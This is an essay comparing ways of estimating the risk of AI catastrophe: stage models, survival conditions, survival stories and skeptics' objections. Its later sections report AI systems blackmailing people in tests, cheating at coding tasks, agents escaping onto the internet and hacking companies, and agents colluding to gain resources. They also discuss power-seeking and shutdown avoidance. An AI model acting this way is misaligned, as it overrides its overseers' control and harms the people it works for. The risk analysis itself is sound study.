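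In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate what share of a car's failures to start came from each cause in a diagram. One group saw six named causes, such as battery or fuel problems, plus "all other problems", to which they gave 8%. Other participants saw the diagram with three of the named causes removed. Based on the first group's estimates, "all other problems" should have risen to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. When the researchers removed the other three causes instead, it should have risen to 61% but reached only 23%. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the missing causes.

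This supports the pessimists' complaint about omitted routes. It also means that the leak term will probably be too small if experts estimate it by answering a single question about everything the model leaves out. But a survival-condition model has the same problem in reverse, because people who see a list of three conditions for survival will tend to forget the ways to survive without them.

To explain results of this kind, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a description seems more likely when it spells out particular possibilities. When they asked students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American, those who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave it an average probability of 58%. Separate judgements of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up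 to 73%. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues found the same effect among doctors in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995). Doctors read about a patient with abdominal pain and gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", which got 50%. When the list named three more diagnoses, those three and "none of the above" together got 69%.

Each question in a stage model draws attention to another way humanity might escape, while each question in a survival-condition model draws attention to another way it might fail. If the doctors' habit carries over, six stage questions will make survival seem more likely than a single question about catastrophe would.

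*Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) provides the nearest evidence for a pull towards 50%. It found that people start from equal probabilities for all the possibilities they have in mind and adjust too little. "Will Sunday be hotter than any other day next week?" brings two possibilities to mind, for a starting point of 1/2, while "Will the hottest day of next week be Sunday?" brings seven to mind, for a starting point of 1/7. The questions mean the same thing, but people's answers leaned towards the starting point that the wording suggested. Each premise in a stage model is a yes-or-no question, so the starting point is 50%.

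| Tendency | Effect on a stage model | Effect on a survival-condition model |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting what the model leaves out | Risk too low | Risk too high |
| Giving more weight to possibilities that are spelled out | Risk too low | Risk too high |
| Leaning towards 50% on every question | Risk too low if the answers should be mostly high, too high if they should be mostly low | Risk too high if the answers should be mostly high, too low if they should be mostly low |

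The last row matters for the dispute between Soares and Carlsmith. Suppose everyone's stated probability is their considered view pulled a tenth of the way toward 50%, so that a considered 100% comes out as 95%. If the pull is the same on every question, it can't be larger than this, because Carlsmith gave his last premise 95%. Removing the pull gives the following totals.

| Whose answers | Total as stated | Total with the pull removed |
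|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, six premises | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Median answers of Carlsmith's reviewers, six premises | 10% | 12% |
| Soares, three premises | 77% | 89% |

A pull of this size makes little difference to Carlsmith's total, because it raised his two lowest answers while lowering the others. It makes much more difference to Soares's, because his answers were all high. The bias that Soares and Yudkowsky describe therefore gives a pessimist good reason to distrust a low product of her own answers, but it does much less to explain why Carlsmith's total was low.

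Experimental evidence also supports multiplying. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) found that people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to a simple bet with a 50% chance. People who judge a long chain as a whole seem to keep their estimate too close to the probability of a single step. An expert who skips the steps and directly estimates the chance that everything goes wrong, or that everything goes right, may therefore overestimate it.

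### Many ways to fail

In a later essay, Soares listed about sixteen survival conditions that he did endorse, in three groups. Some workable plan for using advanced AI safely has to be possible, and a leading developer has to adopt it and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to see every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. Inside the developer, the people who notice warning signs need enough influence to act on them, and the technology must not leak. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

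If survival required meeting sixteen independent conditions, each with a 90% chance, the chance of survival would be 18.5%. At 80% each, it would be only 3%. Soares didn't multiply the probabilities because he saw that this would overstate the risk, the reverse of the error pessimists object to. A civilisation competent enough to meet one condition is more likely to meet the others, and meeting some conditions can make others unnecessary. A very good technical solution, for instance, might remove the need for international coordination. He concluded that survival is more likely than the product suggests, and that listing more conditions could not push its probability below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

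His 90% therefore depends mostly on one judgement, that humanity will handle advanced AI about as badly as he thinks it handled the pandemic. This is close to what Carlsmith had asked for, since he identifies the factor that makes the steps correlated. So someone more hopeful about human competence can reject the conclusion without disputing any item on the list.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing alternative routes can inflate a probability, just as listing necessary stages can deflate one. Ten independent routes to disaster give a 40% chance of disaster if each has a 5% chance, and an 89% chance if each has a 20% chance, so a modest overestimate of every route can greatly raise the total. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* makes a similar point in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that two dozen things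 will change once AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that nobody can prepare for all of them on the first try. The optimist asks whether this isn't the same reasoning that pessimists deride elsewhere.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter and more capable than humans. *Book review: If anyone builds it everyone dies* specifies that the claim applies if people build it in something like present circumstances and with something close to current techniques. Because the claim is conditional, the chance that nobody builds superintelligence is not an objection to it.

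The argument has three main steps. First, training gives an AI system a jumble of goals that fit the training but differ from what its makers wanted, much as evolution favoured having children and produced people who invented contraception. Second, almost any such goal is easier to achieve without humans, who use resources and might interfere. Third, a superintelligence would be able to get rid of humans. MIRI writers think this third step could come about in many ways. According to MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough for AI to outperform humans quickly.

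A conditional claim still needs all its steps. At 95% each, three steps give 86%, and they have to average more than 99% to give 98%. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* attributes a figure above 98% to Yudkowsky and rejects it, although its author finds an AI takeover plausible. Making the claim conditional doesn't bring Carlsmith much closer to the book either. Given that APS systems become possible, his 5.1% becomes 7.9%. (APS systems need not be superintelligent, so the comparison is rough.)

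### The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog revived the old argument about multiplication in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, his review of the book. He named five things that might prevent a catastrophe and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails | Running product of failures |
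|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Superintelligence can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He wrote that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. He thought Silver's case was different because a candidate who passes the first three stages will very probably pass the rest, whereas an AI system that is misaligned and has given no warning might still fail to kill everyone. He added that someone who found the details too hard and answered 50% five times would get about 3%. That is close to his own estimate of 2.6%, which a critic like Soares would see as a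 reason for suspicion.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three of Yudkowsky's mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog had defended his low total partly by taking an "outside view" of each step, which here means falling back on general uncertainty because a question is hard. In Harms's counterexample, humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Someone with no particular knowledge of the year 2093 might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving that year, but doing the same for every year yields a 63% chance of doom.

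Harms's best evidence concerned the third stage, which is the chance that better alignment methods work in a world where ordinary training has already failed. Bentham's Bulldog based his optimism there partly on directing AI systems' drives through reinforcement learning and training them in many environments. These are largely the methods already assumed to have failed, so his estimate did not properly account for that failure. Harms suggested merging the two stages, which on the stated numbers gives a 91% chance that some method works. A fair test of the original answers is to ask people directly for that combined chance and see whether anyone says 91%.

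Harms also argued that the fourth stage consists of several steps. An AI system has to do something frightening, people have to notice, they have to unite against it, they have to win, and then they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%, well short of 60%. He also listed routes to catastrophe that the stages omit, including deliberate misuse, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human control. Bentham's Bulldog had left misuse out of his 2.6% but estimated the risk from other uses of AI separately, at about 8%.

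A commenter on the review objected instead that mistakes in the five estimates are probably correlated. Estimating each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones failed accounts for links between the events, but not between the forecaster's errors. Someone who is too optimistic about human competence will probably be too optimistic about both the third and fourth stages.

Harms proposed using just two stages, one for whether humanity builds superintelligence and one for whether things turn out fine if it does. A shutdown, perhaps prompted by a warning, would then count as agreement with the book's advice and not as a reason to doubt its title. With the first and fourth stages removed, Bentham's Bulldog's other answers give a risk of 7.2%. This is above 5%, the level below which Harms would call someone overconfident or uninformed about the risk from building superintelligence.

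Most of the disagreement remains under the new structure. Harms thought the disagreement about training was the hardest to resolve. Bentham's Bulldog sees today's mostly well-behaved models as evidence that ordinary training works, while Harms thinks they look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. If the chance of failure at each of the two alignment stages is 95% instead of 30%, the five-stage total rises from 2.6% to 26%.

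## Models that list the ways humanity could survive

Bentham's Bulldog reached his 2.6% estimate by listing five things that might save humanity and multiplying the chances that each one fails. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne built a model of the same form but reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that AI has a significant chance of destroying humanity, say at least 5%, because every way of surviving that they examine faces serious difficulties.

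They call these ways of surviving "survival stories", and their model has four.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulties, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Capabilities keep improving, and AI may speed up its own development |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful | Developers are in a race, and one country's ban doesn't stop the others |
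| Alignment | Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | AI systems and people will compete for resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity | Every safety method has weak points, and small risks add up over time |

Some of these stories require less than their names suggest. Alignment requires only that AI systems have no reason to destroy people, not that they be good. A system that cared only about obscure mathematics might qualify. But the authors doubt that such indifference would last, because a developer whose AI ignored everyone and flew off into space would then try to build one it could use.

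Other ways of surviving have more demanding conditions. A technical plateau has to keep AI too weak to destroy humanity, either by itself or in the hands of terrorists. Even without superintelligence, a plateau might fail to protect humanity if millions of roughly human-level systems came to run much of the economy and many weapons. A ban has to last for thousands of years, the period the model covers. The paper considers an accident a likelier trigger for a ban than calm reflection, but small accidents may not frighten people enough, and very large ones are less likely to happen. It gives the example of air pollution, which kills about 7 million people a year without leading to a ban on its sources.

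The long period matters most for oversight. Even if oversight of dangerous AI systems kept the risk of destruction to 0.1% a year, humanity would have only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. Survival here means avoiding extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices. AI systems that took over the government but left people free in their personal lives would not count as destroying humanity.

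### The formula and the estimates

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of safety in a "Swiss cheese" model, a picture from accident prevention in which each barrier is a slice with holes and an accident has to pass through all of them. Write T, C, A and O for technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. Then

P(destruction) = P(not T) × P(not C | not T) × P(not A | not T, not C) × P(not O | not T, not C, not A)

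This is the chain rule again, so the formula doesn't assume that the layers are independent. The authors illustrate it with imaginary forecasters. Each percentage is a story's chance of success if the stories to its left have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
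| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan gives a technical plateau a 10% chance, which leaves 90%. If there is no plateau, she gives a ban a 20% chance of saving humanity, which leaves 72%. Alignment halves that to 36%, and oversight fails in 60% of the remaining cases, so the chance that all four fail is 21.6%.

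The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of 6,561 over the chance of destruction. The paper applies this factor to the chance of survival, but there they differ only by a factor of about three (99.99% against 34%). The paper also contains an error about a "hesitant pessimist" who gives each story between 5% and 25%. It puts the resulting risk between roughly 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴). A fifth layer would reduce it to 24%.

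To defend its figure of at least 5%, the paper supposes that one plateau or the other has an 80% chance of saving humanity. Extremely powerful AI then has a 20% chance of emerging, and keeping the total risk to 5% or less requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works, which the paper considers a strong commitment for an optimist. The requirement sounds weaker when divided between the two stories, because 50% for alignment and 50% for oversight if alignment fails are enough. Anyone who gives each of the four stories a 53% chance of working if the earlier ones fail ends up just below 5%. The case for a higher risk therefore depends on whether the difficulties in the first table should push a forecaster well below even odds on each story.

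### Three structures compared

The survival-story model uses the same arithmetic as Carlsmith's, but it starts from humanity's destruction and lists what could prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues see this as an advantage because skeptics have to explain how humanity survives instead of just finding flaws in a story about how it dies.

| | Carlsmith's stage model | Survival-story model | Survival-condition model |
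|---|---|---|---|
| What the model lists | Steps that must all happen for catastrophe | Ways to survive, any one of which is enough | Conditions that must all hold for survival |
| Risk | Product of the steps | Product of the failures | One minus the product of the conditions |
| Effect of omissions | Missing routes to catastrophe make the risk too low | Missing ways to survive make it too high | Missing ways to survive make it too high |
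| 50% in every slot, in the original version | 1.6% (six steps) | 6.25% (four stories) | 87.5% (three conditions) |
| 50% in every slot, with four slots | 6.25% | 6.25% | 93.75% |

The three conditions come from Soares's illustration. The stage model and the survival-story model give the same answer when they have the same number of slots, because each step towards catastrophe is the failure of something that might have prevented it. Cappelen and colleagues note that denying each premise of the philosopher Leonard Dung's earlier argument for catastrophe gives a survival story.

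The two models differ in how they count futures that nobody listed. Carlsmith's product counts a future as safe if any of his steps fails, even if AI destroys humanity in some other way. The survival-story model counts as lost every future in which all four survival stories fail, including those in which something else saves humanity.

Soares's objection to multiplying uncertain answers also applies to the survival-story model, because each extra way to survive lowers the estimated probability of catastrophe, just as an extra step does in a stage model.

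### Upper and lower bounds

In a commentary on the survival-story paper, Dung proposes using both approaches to bound the risk. Dung argues that a list of survival stories gives an upper bound because it may be missing some, and that a list of destruction stories gives a lower bound for the same reason. An analyst would report the range between the two figures instead of averaging them into one.

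Stories of destruction don't have to form a single chain. Several can add up, provided the analyst counts the second only where the first has not already happened. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a small model of this type. It multiplies the chance p₁ that transformative AI arrives by the chance p₂ that AI then takes over, and lets the takeover end in disaster along two paths:

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

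Humanity escapes after a takeover only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning open to correction. If all four probabilities are 50%, the first path contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of 18.75%. Adding a path can only raise the lower bound, and adding a survival story can only reduce the upper bound. Dung hopes that listing more concrete scenarios of both kinds would gradually narrow the range.

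Dung's example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems. They keep getting more powerful, so neither plateau holds. Many or all of them have goals that conflict with ours, and some are completely outside human control. Yet humanity survives, because any system that tried to take over would face others of similar strength. He compares this to the reason no human has destroyed humanity so far: no individual can, and large groups that might want to would struggle to coordinate.

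The original paper does treat AI systems locked in stable conflict as a limiting case of oversight. Dung thinks this isn't enough, because a forecaster who takes "oversight" to mean people monitoring machines will leave such conflicts out of their probability estimate, even if the definition technically includes them. He similarly rejects a catch-all story because nobody can estimate the probability of a collection of scenarios they haven't thought of.

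In their December 2025 responses to critics, the three philosophers accept that their model gives an upper bound in principle, and are happy to add a fifth story about competing AI systems. In their version, aligned systems restrain misaligned ones, an idea they link to research on using trusted AI systems to supervise more capable ones. Dung's example is less reassuring because it may include no aligned systems at all.

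Cappelen and colleagues also offer a simple argument that several superintelligent systems are safer than one. Suppose alignment has a 30% chance of success. With only one system, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. With many, about 30% of them are aligned, and if all the systems bargain peacefully, humanity survives with roughly 30% of the resources. Most people would prefer that to a 30% chance of keeping all the resources. Cappelen and colleagues caution that the systems might fight, that the misaligned ones might easily destroy humanity anyway, and that aligned systems might be less capable. The argument also assumes that alignment succeeds or fails separately in each system. If developers all rely on the same method and it doesn't work, every system will be misaligned.

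The paper argues that its estimate of the risk is probably not much too high. It compares its method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. He could stay away for some other reason, but that would be odd. The comparison is flawed because people have seen many friends miss parties, whereas nobody has watched a civilisation live through the arrival of superintelligence. Even experienced mechanics, in the experiment on cars that wouldn't start, underestimated how likely the causes missing from the diagram were.

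Still, adding a missing story doesn't change the total risk much unless that story is quite likely to work. One with a 20% chance of working if the other four fail lowers the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 5%, and the pessimist's from 66% to 52%.

### Errors that the bounds don't cover

Dung's range allows for missing stories but not for bad probability estimates for the stories on the list. Suppose the four stories are the only ways to survive, and an accurate estimate for each is 30%. The risk is then 24%. A forecaster who gives each story 50% will report an upper bound of 6.25%, about a quarter of the true figure.

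A lower bound can fail in the same way. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five answers by ten percentage points would increase his 5.1% to 12%. If his original answers were accurate, and the routes he omitted added only the percentage point or two he guessed, this supposed lower bound would be nearly double the true risk.

The biases that affect stage models can push a survival-story model's estimate of the probability of catastrophe in either direction. Overlooking unlisted ways to survive makes the estimate too high, but each question also describes a way to survive, which makes survival seem more likely and the estimate too low. If the second effect is stronger, the estimate is not an upper bound on the risk.

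Dung suggests checking whether the lower bound comes out above the upper bound, since at least one of the estimates must then be wrong. For example, a forecaster who gave every one of Carlsmith's six steps 75% and every survival story 50% would have a lower bound of 18% and an upper bound of 6.25%. The check works best when the same person supplies both sets of estimates, because two people's bounds may cross simply from disagreement. It also can't catch a forecaster who is too optimistic throughout. Her bounds might be 2% and 6%, which pass the check, when the true risk is 24%.

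Both figures must also refer to the same outcome. Carlsmith gave a 95% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, whereas Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving if AI systems rule but leave people their autonomy. Someone who expects such a future could give a high probability of catastrophe in one model and a low one in the other without making a mistake.

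### Whether 50% is a neutral answer

Marco Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that the moderate optimist's 50% for every story isn't the natural choice for someone who has no idea, because the layers are related. The best way to control powerful AI will probably involve other AI systems, and that depends on alignment, so if alignment fails, people also lose much of what they would have used for oversight.

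Grossi divides oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. Starting from 50% for oversight as a whole, and treating both kinds as equally likely, he keeps only the half that can survive a failure of alignment. That leaves oversight with a 25% chance, and the risk becomes

50% × 50% × 50% × 75% = 9.4%

He then adds a third kind of oversight, which works by banning powerful AI and so can't help once a ban has failed. This leaves oversight with a third of its original 50% and raises the risk to 10.4%.

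Grossi's general point is sound, but his figures contradict his assumption that successful alignment guarantees a method of oversight that uses aligned AI. Alignment has a 50% chance, so that method must have at least a 50% chance too, yet his division gives it only 25%. The original formula also needs no correction, because it already uses the chance of oversight given that alignment has failed. Grossi shows that a person who puts that chance at 50% may have forgotten the condition. Even a forecaster who knows nothing about AI knows that failure at one layer makes failure at the next more likely.

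The same appeal to ignorance gives absurd results for a catch-all "something else" story, which Cappelen and colleagues suggest as a possible extension of their model. Grossi gives this story a 50% chance, which halves the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%. If it then turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

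He also describes how one layer could damage another. Suppose a frightening accident leads governments to attempt a ban, and AI research loses its funding. AI systems still become extremely powerful, mostly by improving themselves, while human methods of control have fallen years behind. The formula can include this, since its estimate for oversight assumes that no ban has succeeded. But that assumption covers both a world where nobody tried a ban and a world where a ban failed, and oversight may be much harder in the second.

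The probability of a cultural plateau is not enough to decide whether to campaign for a ban, because a failed attempt can make oversight less likely. Suppose there is no technical plateau and alignment has a 50% chance of success. If nobody attempts a ban, and oversight has a 40% chance of working when alignment fails, the risk is 50% × 60%, or 30%. Now suppose an attempted ban has a 30% chance of success but halves the chance of oversight if it fails. The risk is then 70% × 50% × 80%, or 28%, slightly lower than without the attempt. If the ban's chance of success is only 20%, the risk is 32%, higher than if nobody had tried.

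Cappelen and colleagues give an opposite example, in which better oversight makes a ban less likely. In their scenario, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. With no disaster to alarm anyone, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that people working on safety should also prepare to turn any accident into support for a ban, not that people should let accidents happen.

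### Harm that builds up slowly

The upper bound also assumes that humanity is safe whenever one of the four stories comes true. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues that it might not be. Drawing on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, she describes AI systems that never become extremely powerful but spread through finance, government and the military, making all three more fragile and more dependent on each other. Eventually a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse, which a technical plateau would not prevent.

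She compares a slow AI catastrophe to a financial crisis. Banks can run down their cash reserves for decades without obvious trouble, because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. Small failures don't prompt stricter rules, and eventually reserves are so low that one shock spreads through the whole system. A slow AI catastrophe might also produce no early accident alarming enough to lead to a ban, so two of the four layers could be weaker than they look.

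Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model already covers slow harm because it looks thousands of years ahead. If fairly weak AI systems caused human extinction over several centuries, they would still have been powerful enough to destroy humanity, so by definition there would have been no technical plateau.

That keeps the formula consistent but makes the question harder to answer. A forecaster asked about "scientific barriers" will think about whether progress stops, and probably not about whether today's kind of AI could ruin society by 2500. Asked next about alignment, she may decide that these systems don't aim to destroy anyone and give alignment a high probability. Her total then omits the slow catastrophe, although the definitions include it. Dung's point about competing AI systems applies here with the opposite effect. The overlooked scenario is a way to die, so her estimate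 of the risk is too low.

Write F for "all four stories fail, as the forecaster understands them". Then

P(destruction) = P(F) × P(destruction | F) + P(destruction and not F)

The survival-story model gives P(F), the probability that every listed way of surviving fails. Suppose P(F) is 6.25%, humanity survives by unlisted means in a tenth of those futures, and slow harm destroys it in 2% of the futures where a listed way succeeds. The true risk is then 7.5%, which is higher than the supposed upper bound of 6.25%.

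Vredenburgh also objects that the definition of destruction leaves out a future in which people survive with miserably low wellbeing because AI systems take most of the resources. The authors agree that it does but think such a future is unlikely. They argue that AI systems competing hard enough to push people down to subsistence would probably push them below it and cause extinction. But they also imagine AI systems that seize the Earth and leave humanity in a kind of wildlife refuge, so they do not think that competition always ends in extinction.

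A later model, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), divides existential risk into outcomes that follow a specified AI catastrophe and outcomes that occur without one, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power, and adds the two probabilities. An expert who worries mainly about gradual loss can therefore estimate its probability directly, without stretching the meaning of "technical plateau" to include it.

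## Why skeptics reject the standard causal story

Thorstad attacks a link that Carlsmith's argument depends on, but he does so in papers written after he reviewed Carlsmith's report. In his review, he seemed to accept the model and disagree only about the numbers. He answered all six questions and put the total risk at one in five million, the lowest exact figure from any of the twelve reviewers, and Carlsmith's table lists no complaint from him about the structure. Other skeptics have broader objections. Some think the model leaves out most of what limits AI's effects. Others expect a different kind of catastrophe, or think nobody should assign probabilities to the model's steps at all. Any of these skeptics could express their objection by answering 0.1% to one of Carlsmith's questions.

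### From useful power to catastrophic power

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises both draw on instrumental convergence. This is the idea that some things, such as money, computing power and staying switched on, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all pursue them. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve most goals. The second is that most intelligent agents will therefore pursue power. The argument for catastrophe requires a third, even stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: agents will pursue power so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

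Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he writes that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world. Anyone who thinks AI systems will be different has to show that the systems will care so little about disempowering humanity that they would do it to gain power.

Misalignment alone doesn't show that a system would be dangerous. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. Researchers have found many worse training failures, such as an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place full of keys, collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks mistakes like this become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on broader data. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine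 that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

Some researchers have tried to prove the link mathematically. Alexander Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which is one final outcome, or enter a room that leads to any of three others. If every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely, shutdown ranks first in a quarter of them, and the agent prefers to avoid it in the other three quarters.

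Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture a connection between the two. He also shows that the same counting can give a reassuring answer. If we replace shutdown with a "Dreamland" of, say, ten harmless outcomes, in which the agent counts sheep in slightly different ways and can never leave, the agent's favourite outcome is in Dreamland in ten rankings out of thirteen. By the same reasoning, we should expect most agents to choose Dreamland. A clever agent might see that the ten outcomes are really one, but then the number of outcomes was never a good guide to what it would do.

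Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that training does not pick an agent's values by shuffling them. He values helping an old lady across the street and strongly disvalues robbing her. Someone could swap those two values on paper, but he could not easily have grown up with them reversed. He adds that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, and that they describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

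A pessimist can answer that the honest citizen who doesn't rob banks has values that AI systems will lack. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's case that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong ones, and that building it would then be lethally dangerous. It is an introduction to the subject, not a reply to Thorstad, but it identifies what the two sides disagree about. Thorstad's examples apply to AI systems if training reliably gives them values that restrain them. Otherwise, the usefulness of power becomes much more worrying.

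In the model's graph, Thorstad's objection adds a question between premises 3 and 4 about how badly misaligned the systems are, since only severe misalignment would lead to a catastrophic grab for power. The existing questions can represent this objection fairly well without the addition. For example, lowering Carlsmith's probability for premise 4 from 65% to 1% cuts his overall estimate from 5.1% to 0.08%.

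It is harder to say how low the probability should be. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, not that it is false. Someone he persuades should return to the probability she would have given without those arguments, which might be 1% or 20%. Neither paper justifies a probability as low as one in five million.

### What friendly chatbots are evidence of

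In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that training gives AI systems roughly the values their designers want. They run an AI company, Mechanize, and open the paper by saying that their critics expect their work to destroy the world, so they have a large stake in the answer. They are arguing against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which compares training to evolution and concludes that nobody can predict what an AI system will end up wanting.

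Barnett and colleagues think a child's upbringing is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is. Evolution can only change genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, directly adjusts all the connections in the network. Barnett and colleagues give the example that someone raised where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

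They also discuss six pieces of evidence for "alien drives" from the book's online appendix, including cases of models blackmailing people in tests, cheating at coding and calling themselves "MechaHitler". They reply that all six kinds of behaviour are recognisably human, and rare. That is a fair criticism of the word "alien", but it matters less to a risk model. Carlsmith's fourth premise is about whether AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and a system with human-like drives could do that too, since many humans want power.

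Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no observation could count against the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its motives, because developers trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody believes that without specific evidence. This comparison is more persuasive than it should be, because we have long experience with coworkers and very little with advanced AI.

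How much a friendly chatbot should reassure us depends on how likely we would be to see one if alignment had failed. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that current methods produce badly misaligned systems, and thinks friendly chatbots are 90% likely if the methods work. If she thinks they are 80% likely even when the methods fail, seeing them lowers her probability of misalignment only to 47%. If she thinks they are 20% likely, it falls to 18%. Yudkowsky and Soares reason roughly as in the first case, and Barnett and colleagues as in the second. They disagree about a probability that a stage model leaves out, because the model covers future events and not the evidence about them.

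The evidence has also changed since November 2025, when Barnett and colleagues wrote that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI broke loose in May 2026 and got onto the internet, and that in July they began hacking other companies. It also describes groups of agents working together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. These incidents fall far short of an attempt to disempower humanity, so they don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but they do show AI systems pursuing resources and access that nobody meant them to have. They also suggest that a polite conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence of how agents behave when left to work on their own.

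### Institutions, bottlenecks and repairs

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity gets only one try at aligning superintelligence, because AI is too weak to kill everyone beforehand and nobody can correct it afterwards. Barnett and colleagues also argue that this standard story leaves out a long period in between, when AI systems would be about as powerful as Microsoft. Nobody could easily shut Microsoft down, but it couldn't take over the world either. AI systems with that much power would sometimes misbehave, and developers would find and fix the faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

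In a graph, this would be a loop from deployment to accidents to repairs to the next deployment. Carlsmith's six premises contain no such loop, although he considered early accidents when estimating the probability of the fourth.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this objection. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects treating it as something like a separate species. They expect AI to change society a great deal, but slowly, because people in many fields take decades to put an invention to use.

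Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep this view while expecting AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. They sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and their effects on society. Many AI executives take the potential seriously but neglect the bottlenecks, for example when they predict a century of progress in a few years. Some of the industry's strongest critics do the same, because they assume that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues want people to take both seriously. AI may well speed up drug discovery, they say, but clinical trials would still take years, so the next question is whether drug testing can become faster too.

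Skeptics don't claim that AI is weak or safe. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in initial tests. They want several defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected.

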